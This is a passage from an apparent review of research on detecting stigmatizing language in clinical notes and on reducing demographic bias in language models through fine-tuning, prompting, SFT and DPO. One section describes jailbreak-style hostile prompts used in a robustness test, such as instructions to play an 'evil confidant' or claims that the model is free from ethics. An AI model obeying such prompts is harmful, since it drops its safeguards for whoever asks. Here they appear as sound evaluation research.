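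The notes that contain a listed term are a better test, and the fine-tuned model's lead over prompting was larger on them, so it had evidently learned something about context. But rules also produced many of those labels, so the model could have learned a rule, such as one about quotation marks, without learning what makes language stigmatizing.

Sethi and colleagues also tested the model on intensive-care notes from the University of Wisconsin, which they labelled in the same way. It was 97.9 per cent accurate on a sample of 4,144 notes, half of them stigmatizing. On the full set of 288,130 notes, of which only 0.72 per cent were stigmatizing, its macro-F1 fell to 0.759.

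That average doesn't show how the model did on the rare class. F1 on the harmless notes must be close to 1, so F1 on the stigmatizing ones was only about 0.52. If the model still caught 98 per cent of the stigmatizing notes, little more than a third of its alerts were correct, and a busy doctor might soon ignore them.

A low rate of correct alerts matters less for cleaning training data, a use that *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* proposes. On the same assumption, deleting every flagged Wisconsin note would remove only about 2 per cent of the collection.

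The addiction specialist reviewed 93 notes that the fine-tuned model had flagged as stigmatizing but that were labelled as not stigmatizing, and judged that the model was right about 10. Sethi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can recognize stigmatizing language beyond its training data. However, one of their examples, "alcoholic cirrhosis", appears in 4,799 of their own labelled notes. The model was also inconsistent, reversing 45 of the 93 decisions when they asked it to explain them.

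### Moving to another hospital or specialty

Whether a word stigmatizes a patient can depend on its context. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* describes a tool for detecting language that casts doubt on patients. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages with stigmatizing terms from clinical notes, but only 2,337 contained terms that bear on a patient's credibility. Reviewers counted "he insists he has stopped drinking" as doubting the patient but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist". Their agreement was high (0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance), and the tool was 92 per cent accurate.

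*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt* tested whether such judgements transfer. The researchers chose 55 loaded terms and extracted short passages around them, 1,015 from childbirth notes at Mount Sinai in New York and 275 from discharge summaries across several specialties at a Boston hospital. Three clinicians labelled the passages as stigmatizing, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.86 on 100 passages that all three read.

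The clinicians counted "difficult extraction", which describes a delivery, as neutral, but "difficult historian" as stigmatizing because it blames a patient for giving a poor account of their illness.

The researchers trained and tuned the models on the New York passages only. These are F1 scores on held-out passages from each hospital:

| Model | Method | New York | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron (345 million parameters) | Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.66 |
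| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Med42 (70 billion) | Prompted with examples | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Prompted with examples | 0.84 | 0.59 |

GatorTron's score fell by 31 per cent, although the paper reports a drop of 44 per cent. In Boston, its lead over the best prompted model was within the margin of error, and the fine-tuned Llama did worse than both prompted models. The advice in the paper's title is therefore more suitable for a hospital that labels its own notes than for one that uses a detector developed elsewhere.

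The researchers attribute the loss more to the change of specialty than to the change of hospital. A model trained on the mixed Boston passages scored 0.80 in Boston and 0.71 in New York, a much smaller loss. But the specialty and the hospital changed together in both directions, so their effects cannot be separated. Vocabulary probably also contributed. Thirteen of the 55 terms never appeared in the New York notes, so nearly a quarter of the Boston passages centred on a term absent from the training data.

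### Teaching materials for medical students

Salavati, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Detection of Inappropriate Language in Medical School Curricula*, looked for biased or inappropriate language in teaching materials for medical students. Their data came from over 12,000 pages of syllabuses, slides and readings at the University of Washington. Trained annotators marked more than 4,000 excerpts for such language. The six categories of inappropriate language included outdated terms, vague references to age, and labels such as "diabetics". Several annotators reviewed each excerpt, and the researchers kept every label that any of them assigned.

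The main score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random inappropriate excerpt above a random acceptable one. Random guessing scores 0.5. DistilBERT, a small model, reached 0.94 after fine-tuning, while prompted Llama models and GPT-4o scored between 0.49 and 0.55. The general-purpose Llama models flagged every excerpt, so they missed no inappropriate ones, but only 18 per cent of the excerpts they flagged were inappropriate.

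Fine-tuning worked best with hard negatives, which are acceptable excerpts that resemble inappropriate ones. For example, "psychomotor retardation" is a correct clinical term that resembles the outdated "mental retardation". Salavati and colleagues added many unflagged excerpts that mentioned sex, age or a condition, and the AUC for detecting labels like "diabetics" rose from 0.73 to 0.91. Some of these negatives are questionable. One published example contains "cancer patients", which would be "patients with cancer" under the usual person-first rule.

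The annotators accepted "alcoholic hepatitis" because "alcoholic" describes the disease, not the person. But in the intensive-care data, "alcoholic cirrhosis" is among the five most common stigmatizing terms. A detector that learned either dataset perfectly would therefore make mistakes when scored against the other's labels.

### Labelling costs and uneven detectors

Stigmatizing passages can be rare, so annotators must read a lot of ordinary text to find and label them. For the ENGAGE project on home nursing, Zhang and colleagues plan to have four annotators read each of 10,000 notes, and expect only 10 to 20 per cent to contain stigmatizing language.

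Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, found that detecting stigmatizing language may take far fewer labels than fine-tuning uses. They used 5,043 sentences from Boston discharge summaries, which a clinician and two research assistants had labelled for an earlier study (kappa above 0.9). RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.931 after fine-tuning on 3,543 of the sentences, while the best prompted model reached 0.901 with 32 labelled examples.

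The fine-tuned detectors' accuracy also varied more with the patient's sex, age and race than that of models prompted with up to 16 examples per class. A hospital that used such a detector to correct its notes would leave more of the stigmatizing language in some groups' records, even if the detector was accurate on average.

A word list can also leave out the stigma that matters most to a group. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* covers 754 notes, about half of them on gender-expansive patients, whose gender identity or expression falls outside conventional categories. Annotators found stigmatizing language in 62 per cent of these patients' notes and 26 per cent of the others (kappa 0.85). Three-quarters of the stigmatizing notes on gender-expansive patients misgendered the patient. A list of addiction terms would miss misgendering, which may involve only a wrong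 pronoun.

### How biased notes change a model's decisions

Stigmatizing notes can affect care even if no patient reads them, because models given the notes recommend different treatment. *Artificial Intolerance* tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia.

Each condition had a neutral note and versions with 1 to 21 stigmatizing phrases. Some phrases cast doubt on the patient's account, as in "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Others blamed or disparaged the patient. The researchers kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same and produced 128 versions of each note with different names, ages and other personal details.

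The models then chose among four courses of action, scored 0, 50, 50 and 100 points from least to most intense. For sickle cell pain, the choices ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid, to a high dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid.

All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. A single phrase significantly changed their choices, and more phrases had a larger effect. Phrases expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which no laboratory test can confirm, and smallest for sickle cell disease. Wording had a far larger effect than the patient's race, sex, age or name. The models also answered a ten-item questionnaire about their attitudes to the patient, and the answers became more negative in every model and condition.

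The scoring assumes that more treatment is better, which is not always true of opioids or scans. The researchers say that only the framing of the notes changed, but some pairs also differ in the facts they report. One neutral note reads that the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while the stigmatizing version reads that he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful doctor might treat those two patients differently. Such pairs may account for some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

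The researchers tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. More step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from that version helped less. The researchers suggest that models are bad at spotting the wording that influences them. A model fine-tuned to detect or rewrite such wording might do better, but they did not test one.

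### Writing notes without the words

None of these detectors writes notes. Sethi and colleagues say the next step is to correct notes without changing their meaning, which the ENGAGE project plans to test.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a scale for physicians to rate a model's summary of a patient's records on nine qualities, including freedom from stigmatizing language. Seven physicians completed 779 ratings and agreed well with one another overall. Each rating took about ten minutes, so using the scale to test a model fine-tuned to write better notes would be slow but feasible.

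### Testing with patients who differ in one detail

Researchers test whether a model treats patients equally by changing a patient's personal details while keeping the medical facts the same. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, adds one phrase to each emergency case, such as a statement that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) has about 69,000 examples in three sets that differ in the patient's pronouns. Neither paper uses the altered cases to train models.

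Such tests have found large differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 demographic versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. *Artificial Intolerance* found small demographic effects, but it covered only four conditions and a different set of decisions, so its results don't show that the problem has gone away.

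Fine-tuning on ordinary notes might make a model less sensitive to such details. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Flan-T5 models to find social factors, such as unemployment, housing problems or lack of transport, in cancer patients' notes. Two annotators independently labelled 300 of the 800 notes, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 for any social factor and 0.76 for harmful ones.

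To test for bias, Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 insert a race or ethnicity and a sex into invented sentences, so that "widower" might become "Hispanic widower". They then counted how often a model's label changed:

| Task | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Any social factor | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Harmful social factors only | 9.9% | 18.2% |

The fine-tuned models were steadier than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT is a different model, so the difference may not be due to fine-tuning. Testing Flan-T5 before and after training would have been more informative. Like Qian and colleagues' fairscore, the test lacked a baseline for harmless edits.

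The task involved labelling rather than treatment, but the labels could affect who gets help. The fine-tuned model correctly identified 45 of the 48 patients with a harmful social factor, while the billing codes in their records identified one.

### Training on swapped patients

In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) used altered cases for training as well as testing. They started with 1,734 difficult cases from a series in *JAMA* and its sister journals. Each has a patient description, a question with four possible answers, and an expert discussion of the correct answer.

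The researchers removed cases on pregnancy and women's health, and those that already mentioned ethnicity. They rewrote the remaining cases to vary the patient's gender (male, female or unspecified) and ethnicity (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, White or unspecified). This is counterfactual data augmentation applied to whole patients, and the correct answer stays the same in every version.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples to choose the answer, and another on 4,044 examples to write the explanation. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the first copy's accuracy on patients whose sex or ethnicity was specified and its accuracy on patients for whom it was not.

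| Patient | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

Benkirane and colleagues report that training reduced gender bias. The gap between women and men narrowed from 1.6 points to 1.0, but the model now did worse on both than on patients of unspecified sex, and the widest gap among the three versions grew from 2.5 points to 3.5.

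They acknowledge that the differences between ethnic groups grew. The widest gap among the five groups rose from 6.0 to 7.9 points, and accuracy for Black patients went from the highest to the lowest.

These differences are small for a test with only 96 original cases, where a gap of 2.5 points corresponds to between two and three cases. The results are too noisy to show that training harmed Black patients, but they give little reason to believe that it made the model fair.

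The study also measured how often the model answered correctly, so a gap means that the model made more mistakes about one group, whether it ordered too much care or too little.

Prompting did not reliably solve the problem either. An instruction to avoid bias lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by about 3 to 4 points for every sex and had mixed effects in other models. The more recent *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports more encouraging results for step-by-step reasoning, which changed how often significant race and sex differences appeared without significantly affecting accuracy.

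For the copy that wrote explanations, Benkirane and colleagues scored how strongly each explanation leaned toward words associated with women or men. For female patients, the median score fell from 3.02, which is strongly feminine, to 0.13. But a related score in the same study changes when "he is sick" becomes "she is sick", so the drop may partly mean that the model wrote about the disease and mentioned the patient less. The change also varied by specialty, with the lean nearly disappearing in dermatology and the explanations becoming more masculine in cardiology.

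Training on swapped cases can leave such gaps because the usual loss never compares the versions. For a case with versions x₁ to xₙ and one correct answer y, the loss is

L = − Σⱼ log p(y | xⱼ)

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.70 for a man and 0.50 for an otherwise identical woman. The total loss is 0.36 + 0.69, or 1.05. If training raises the man's probability to 0.95 and leaves the woman's at 0.50, the loss drops to 0.74 even though the gap more than doubles. With enough training, both probabilities should approach 1 on the training cases, but that does not guarantee equal accuracy on new ones.

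Developers could penalize a model for answering versions of the same case differently. That would target the gap directly but would be harmful where sex or ancestry changes the likely diagnosis. Clinicians would need to identify those cases beforehand, and Benkirane and colleagues say the lack of clinicians was a notable weakness of their own study.

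## Training on bias-test questions and worked reasoning

Questions from the bias test BBQ make convenient training data because each comes with a correct answer. Fine-tuning a model on some of them can raise its score on the rest to nearly 100 per cent. A high score is then weaker evidence of fairness than usual, because the model may have learned to answer BBQ's questions without becoming fairer on other tasks, or it may have learned to answer "unknown" even when the text gives the answer.

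### One question and its training targets

One BBQ question that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN DEBIAS*, use as an example is about two candidates for an engineering job. In the ambiguous form, Daniel and Susan both got hard maths questions at the interview, and the model must choose who is good at maths. The disambiguated form adds that Daniel got every question wrong, while Susan did so well that she got the job. The training target can be the answer alone or the answer with reasoning:

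| Form | Answer alone | Answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Can't answer | Both candidates faced hard questions, but the text doesn't mention how either of them did. Can't answer. |
| Disambiguated | Susan | Daniel got every question wrong, and Susan did well enough to get the job. Susan. |

The reasoning in the table is invented, but it resembles the explanations that Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) used as training data in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*.

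If a model is trained to produce only the answer, the loss depends on just a few tokens, and the model can reduce it by using any clue that predicts them. Written reasoning adds many more tokens, most of them about what the text does and doesn't contain, so the model gets much more practice at checking the text before it answers.

### How a model learns to overuse "unknown"

If a training set contains only ambiguous questions, every target is "can't answer", so a model can bring its loss close to zero by giving that reply to everything. In preliminary runs, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the disambiguated questions made the model refuse too often.

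They therefore trained on equal numbers of both forms. With that mixture, a model that ignored the text could do no better than give "can't answer" a probability of 0.5 and each person 0.25. Its average loss would be

−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.25) = 1.04

and it could go lower only by using the text.

Even with a balanced set, a model could learn to name a person whenever the text is long, because the disambiguated questions are longer. A third type of question would reveal this shortcut by adding a sentence that doesn't help answer the question, such as "Daniel arrived early and Susan came by bus."

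To detect overuse of "unknown", researchers need to test on held-out questions of both forms and report accuracy on each separately. They should also keep all questions from one template on the same side of the split, because a random split would put near-copies of many training questions in the test set. Holding out a whole category, such as disability, would be an even harder test.

### Fine-tuning on BBQ itself

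Zhang and colleagues used six BBQ categories: age, gender, disability, nationality, physical appearance and sexual orientation. They balanced the sample within each category and put 60 per cent of it in the training set and 20 per cent each in the development and test sets. They don't describe keeping templates separate across the three sets.

Their baseline was ordinary LoRA training for one pass over the data. The table shows percentage scores before and after this training, and higher is better in every column.

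| Model | BBQ, ambiguous | BBQ with hostile prompts | Open-ended fairness | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.9 → 98.1 | 46.9 → 91.5 | 95.9 → 93.7 | 69.6 → 69.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 → 96.6 | 34.5 → 89.5 | 95.2 → 90.9 | 72.0 → 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4 → 97.1 | 49.1 → 90.7 | 91.9 → 90.6 | 75.2 → 75.0 |

The hostile prompts were instructions to play an evil confidant, statements that the model was free from all ethics about equality, or 100 random tokens placed before the question. Training made the models much more resistant to these prompts and hardly changed their general ability. But all three models got slightly worse on the open-ended fairness test, in which another model judged their free-form answers. This was the only test on which the bias training made every model worse, and it is the one closest to ordinary use.

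The BBQ column covers only ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on disambiguated questions after training, so their results can't show whether the balanced data prevented overuse of "unknown".

They also tried full-parameter training, which reached nearly 100 per cent on BBQ but reduced general ability to about 30 per cent. Most of the general tests are multiple-choice with four options, so 30 per cent is little better than guessing. The model overfitted to the benchmark, doing well on questions like those it trained on at the expense of other tasks. However, the result appears only in a footnote that doesn't give the learning rate, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

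Prompting did surprisingly well compared with training. When the researchers asked the untrained models to answer again without relying on stereotypes, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose to 90.3 per cent for Llama 3 and 88.0 per cent for Llama 3.1. On open-ended fairness, general ability and a separate test of implicit bias, both models also scored higher with the prompt than after LoRA training. With the prompt, Mistral gained only 2.4 points on BBQ and did worse than before under hostile prompts.

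Zhang and colleagues' method trains far fewer weights. They collected ten biased and ten unbiased responses in each category and looked for neurons (here, single columns of the attention matrices) whose effect was consistent within each group of responses but different between the two. Training only those neurons raised accuracy on ambiguous questions to between 97 and 98 per cent. Open-ended fairness rose slightly in two models and barely changed in the third.

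They call these "self-debiasing neurons", partly because silencing them cut accuracy on ambiguous questions to between 2 and 5 per cent. But accuracy on those questions is the share of "can't answer" replies. A model that named Daniel half the time and Susan the other half would score zero without favouring either. The neurons may therefore help a model withhold a guess on any subject, not only where a stereotype is involved.

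### Training a model to correct its own reasoning

In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 10,000 BBQ questions with reasoning written by GPT-4o, aiming to teach it to recover when its reasoning begins with a stereotype. Models that reason step by step often fail to do this. In tests on models without this training, the researchers forced the reasoning to open with a biased sentence, such as the claim that chief executives need to be dominant and so the man is the better candidate. The models wrote something like "wait" or "but" in 12 to 33 per cent of cases, yet they usually still reached the biased conclusion.

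For each question *x*, the training data contain a good response y⁺ and a biased response y⁻ that the untrained model produced. An instruction *t* asks for a review of the biased response. The loss is

L = −log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁺ | x, y⁻, t)

The first term is plain SFT. The second trains the model to write the good response after seeing the bad one. Feng and colleagues also trained a version with only the first term, which lets readers separate the two effects.

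These are the accuracies of Qwen3-8B and the two trained versions when they answered directly:

| Test | Untrained | Plain SFT | SFT with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 95.2 | 94.2 | 96.8 |
| UnQover (ambiguous questions) | 97.3 | 93.9 | 99.5 |
| Predicting income | 63.1 | 65.4 | 66.5 |
| Predicting credit risk | 52.2 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| Recognizing toxic comments | 72.4 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 68.8 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
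| Science questions | 83.7 | 89.6 | 92.9 |
| School maths | 87.2 | 83.1 | 86.2 |

CrowS-Pairs is a classification task here. The model labels each sentence as expressing a stereotype or not, so the ideal score is 100 and guessing scores about 50.

Plain SFT made the model worse on five of the eight tests, including BBQ, the source of its training questions. The version with correction did better than plain SFT on all eight, but worse than the original model on toxic comments, CrowS-Pairs and maths.

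A second set of results includes the forced biased start:

| Test | Plain SFT | SFT with correction |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, normal start | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| BBQ, biased start | 92.8 | 96.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, normal start | 59.4 | 67.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs, biased start | 56.1 | 61.6 |

Plain SFT scores 97.7 per cent on BBQ here but 94.2 in the first table, and Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference. Either way, it scored high on familiar questions but not far above chance on CrowS-Pairs.

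On BBQ, the biased opening lowered the plain version's accuracy by 4.9 points and the correcting version's by only 2.2, as intended. On CrowS-Pairs, the correcting version lost more accuracy than the plain one, 5.8 points against 3.3. It was still the more accurate of the two, but its lead shrank, which doesn't support the claim that a biased opening widens that lead. The correcting version explicitly revised the biased opening in only 34 per cent of BBQ cases and 24 per cent of CrowS-Pairs cases.

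The largest difference appeared when the researchers asked each model to review an answer and improve it. The plain SFT model's score fell from 94.2 to 24.3 per cent on BBQ and from 65.9 to 23.5 per cent on CrowS-Pairs, while the correcting version's scores hardly changed. Guessing on a two-choice task would score about 50 per cent, so the plain model was probably failing to give usable answers, and the drop doesn't show that it became more prejudiced. Three training passes over one kind of question seem to have left it unable to handle a different kind of request.

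The evidence from Feng and colleagues is best treated as coming from one model. They report that the method works equally well on Llama 3.1 8B, but almost all the published Llama scores are identical to the Qwen scores to the decimal place, even in maths. Two different models would not produce scores that match so closely.

### Reasoning about ordinary texts

Kabra and colleagues took their training questions from SQuAD-v2, a reading test about ordinary subjects such as Roman history and television channels. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage. Their method is called reasoning-guided fine-tuning (ReGiFT). A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answers each question and writes out its reasoning, and a program discards every example with a wrong final answer. A smaller model then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers.

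The researchers tested the result on BBQ's questions about age, religion and nationality. For comparison, they trained the same models on SQuAD-v2 answers without reasoning. These are the accuracies on age, with ambiguous questions first and disambiguated ones second:

| Model | Untrained | Answers only | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8 / 77.8 | 71.3 / 63.8 | 75.8 / 93.3 |
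| Mistral 7B | 6.8 / 80.4 | 70.3 / 68.9 | 82.6 / 85.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 14.6 / 71.1 | 65.0 / 60.5 | 77.9 / 87.3 |

The middle column shows that models trained on answers alone overuse "unknown". All three became much better at ambiguous questions but 11 to 14 points worse at disambiguated ones, where the text gives the answer. Overall accuracy can hide this decline, as it did for Llama, whose overall score rose from 46.8 to 67.6 per cent.

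Training with reasoning raised both figures. For Llama, it added less than five points on ambiguous questions but 29 on disambiguated ones. Its main benefit was therefore to stop the model from answering "unknown" when the question gave enough information to answer. Asking the models to think step by step without fine-tuning did not have this effect, and it lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions about age in two of the three models.

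The training data contain nothing about fairness, as Kabra and colleagues emphasize, but they closely match what BBQ rewards. The models had to write "Not in background" when a passage lacked the answer, and SQuAD-v2 gives them practice at this. They may have scored very low before training partly because they didn't use the required phrase. SQuAD-v2 does have an advantage over BBQ as training data, because its unanswerable questions also come with full passages, so a short text is not a reliable sign that the answer is missing.

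The quality of the reasoning mattered more than the quantity. A fifth of the data gave Llama nearly the same scores on age as the full set (72.5 and 93.5 per cent). When trained only on reasoning that led to wrong answers, it scored about 16 per cent on both forms. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't catch bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### ReGiFT in an outside comparison

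Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, found more mixed results for ReGiFT. They compared it with six other existing methods and their own, KnowBias, which involves no training. KnowBias finds neurons that contribute to the right answers on 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. It then amplifies those neurons while the model runs.

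Across several bias tests, KnowBias had the best average rank of the eight methods on all three models. ReGiFT came second on Qwen3-4B, tied for second on Llama 3.1 8B and came fourth on Llama 3.2 3B. But on BBQ's ambiguous questions, ReGiFT's bias score was further from zero than the untrained model's in six of nine comparisons, though most of the changes were small. The largest increases, of about 0.04, were for race and religion in Qwen3-4B.

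The two papers can both be right, because Kabra and colleagues report only accuracy, while Pan and colleagues report only bias scores for BBQ. A model can guess less often and still lean toward the stereotype when it does guess.

Without accuracy figures, the comparison also can't show whether ReGiFT made these models overuse "unknown" where the text gives the answer. The bias scores on disambiguated questions are little help. For the untrained models they range in size from 0.69 to 0.95, but a model that answered every question correctly would score about zero, because the correct answer fits the stereotype about half the time. Pan and colleagues may have calculated the score differently from BBQ's creators.

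They did measure general ability, and ReGiFT lowered it on all four tests of common sense and science in every model:

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 51.0 → 49.3 | 77.8 → 72.3 | 57.8 → 48.7 |
| COPA | 60.7 → 44.4 | 86.2 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 59.6 |
| ARC, harder questions | 54.3 → 50.7 | 87.8 → 81.9 | 61.1 → 56.5 |
| ARC, easier questions | 68.1 → 63.1 | 96.4 → 92.7 | 76.1 → 71.2 |

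Some of the average loss of 6.5 points may come from the test setup. Pan and colleagues list a limit of 30 tokens per answer for their main experiments, while ReGiFT's reasoning averaged 140 tokens for correct answers in the original study. If the limit applied to ReGiFT, it would have cut off many responses before the model reached its answer.

### What BBQ can still distinguish

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 per cent on BBQ before Feng and colleagues trained it, which left little room to show improvement. After their later training stages, it scored between 96.8 and 97.1 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, scores this high vary by about one point either way by chance, so the differences between those stages could be due to chance.

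Most of the remaining errors also do not involve stereotypes. In a sample of 1,000 questions, the untrained Qwen model made 89 errors, and only 29 per cent of them involved reasoning that relied on a stereotype. In one published example, the model correctly works out that a Japanese guest was the polite one but then selects the British guest, which is hardly evidence of prejudice against Japanese people.

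BBQ remains useful for finding models that say "unknown" too often, if researchers report results for both forms of its questions. Hostile prompts also still revealed differences between the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where untrained Llama 3's score fell from 66.6 to 34.5 per cent.

Removing the "unknown" option reveals something else. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, made five open models choose between the two people in ambiguous questions about gender. Their score is

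B = (stereotyped choices − opposite choices) / all choices

and they multiply it by 100. All five models leaned toward the stereotype, with scores from 6.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 23.5 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A score of 23.5 means that the model made the stereotyped choice about 62 per cent of the time.

The lean generally grew when the researchers added mistakes typical of English learners, such as wrong prepositions and missing articles. With errors in about 20 per cent of the words, at the upper end of what learners typically produce, the score was higher than for clean text in all five models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 17.3 to 23.2. The pattern was less regular at lower error rates, and the largest Qwen model's score fell at first.

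A model that has learned to reply "can't answer" to BBQ questions could keep its old preference in tasks that don't allow that answer, such as ranking job applicants. None of the fine-tuning experiments above tested this by removing the "can't answer" option. Such a forced choice is artificial, because a model in use can often reply that it doesn't know.

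## Example answers compared with ranked answers

SFT on good answers seems to work better than preference training on ranked ones when the model has to learn a form of answer it rarely produces, or when there are fewer than about 1,000 examples. Preference training seems to work better when the model already produces both good and bad answers and only has to favour the good ones. Few experiments on demographic bias have compared the methods on the same data, and the two main ones reached opposite results.

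### What the DPO loss rewards

For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) as

L = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The developer chooses β, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the copy.

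At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the DPO loss is ln 2, or 0.69, for every pair. Suppose β is 0.1, and training halves the better answer's probability but divides the worse answer's by 100. The DPO loss falls to 0.52 because the better answer has become more probable relative to the worse one, although the SFT loss on the better answer would have risen by 0.69 because that answer has become less probable. Since both answers are now less probable, the model must write other answers more often, and the DPO loss doesn't depend on what those are.

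Comparing two answers also lets DPO concentrate on the differences between them. SFT makes everything about the good answer more probable, including its length and tone. If both answers in a DPO pair have the same length and tone, those features can't help to separate them.

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, and nothing in it stops the model at neutrality. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, its StereoSet stereotype score fell continuously, and they warn that the bias will reverse unless the developer controls the training precisely. Their SFT run on balanced data seldom overshot neutrality.

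### Assertive and caring workers

The strongest result for SFT comes from *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025). The model had to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. Because stereotypes link assertive traits with men and caring ones with women, Mahesh required each sentence to include at least one of ten assertive words, such as "ambitious" or "decisive", and at least one of ten caring words, such as "empathetic" or "loyal".

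For SFT, a program filled 18 templates with these words to make 750 sentences, 50 for each of 15 occupations. For DPO, Mahesh used 750 pairs in which the better sentence had both kinds of trait and the worse one did not. Mahesh kept five other occupations out of the training data. Each method was used to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA for three passes, with three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each combination of traits.

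| Traits in the output | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.87 | 4.51 |
| Assertive only | 0.01 | 18.36 |
| Caring only | 0.10 | 10.85 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 66.29 |

The mathematics of DPO doesn't support Mahesh's general claim that ranking cannot teach a model to meet two requirements at once. Mahesh reasons that a pair shows only that one answer is better than another. But as Ferrara and colleagues explain, ideal preference training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose sentences that met both requirements earned a reward 1 higher than all others, and β was 0.1, as in Mahesh's runs. The odds of writing such a sentence would rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that originally met both requirements 1 per cent of the time would meet them more than 99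 per cent of the time after training.

However, the model may not have learned that rule from the pairs. In the published example, the worse sentence describes someone as "ambitious and driven to create bold structures", which includes only assertive traits. If the other worse sentences were similar, nothing in the data marked sentences without trait words as bad, and two-thirds of the DPO outputs were such sentences. Mahesh also used a learning rate four times as high for SFT as for DPO (0.0002 against 0.00005) and did not test equal rates.

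The test also suited SFT because the training templates contained the words that the test counts. The model could pass by reproducing a training sentence with a different job title. Mahesh doesn't report results for the held-out occupations separately. Only 20 of the 15,000 SFT outputs failed, so the model probably handled new job titles well, but that required little generalization beyond the templates.

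A model can also fail the test without stereotyping anyone, for example by writing "The nurse was checking the charts before the morning round". GPT-4o, with no extra training, used none of the twenty words in 87 per cent of its outputs, and two larger Llama models used none in about 80 per cent. The DPO model's figure was 66 per cent, so it may have moved some way toward the target. Mahesh did not test the original Llama 3.1 8B, so the size of any movement is unknown.

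The result supports using SFT to teach a fixed requirement, such as a rule about which words to use, from a few hundred examples. It provides little evidence about which method better reduces stereotyping.

### The same stereotypes as answers and as pairs

In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and DPO more closely, using six open models. They trained the models on 8,497 next-sentence items from StereoSet, resampled to balance race, gender, profession and religion. For example, after a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, the SFT target was "She is a young woman with perfect vision." DPO paired this target with a worse answer about an older white man with glasses. Both methods used LoRA, the same learning rate and 20 passes through the data.

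Xu and colleagues tested the models on BBQ's ambiguous questions, using a prompt that offered only the two people as answers and asked for one of them. Their score is the percentage of replies that do not follow the stereotype, either because they name the other person or because they object that it's impossible to tell. DPO scored higher than SFT in five of the six models, and SFT did not noticeably raise the score in any of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 52.4 before training, 52.1 after SFT and 58.6 after DPO.

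The kinds of reply help explain the difference. These are percentages for two of the models, with the last column calculated from the others:

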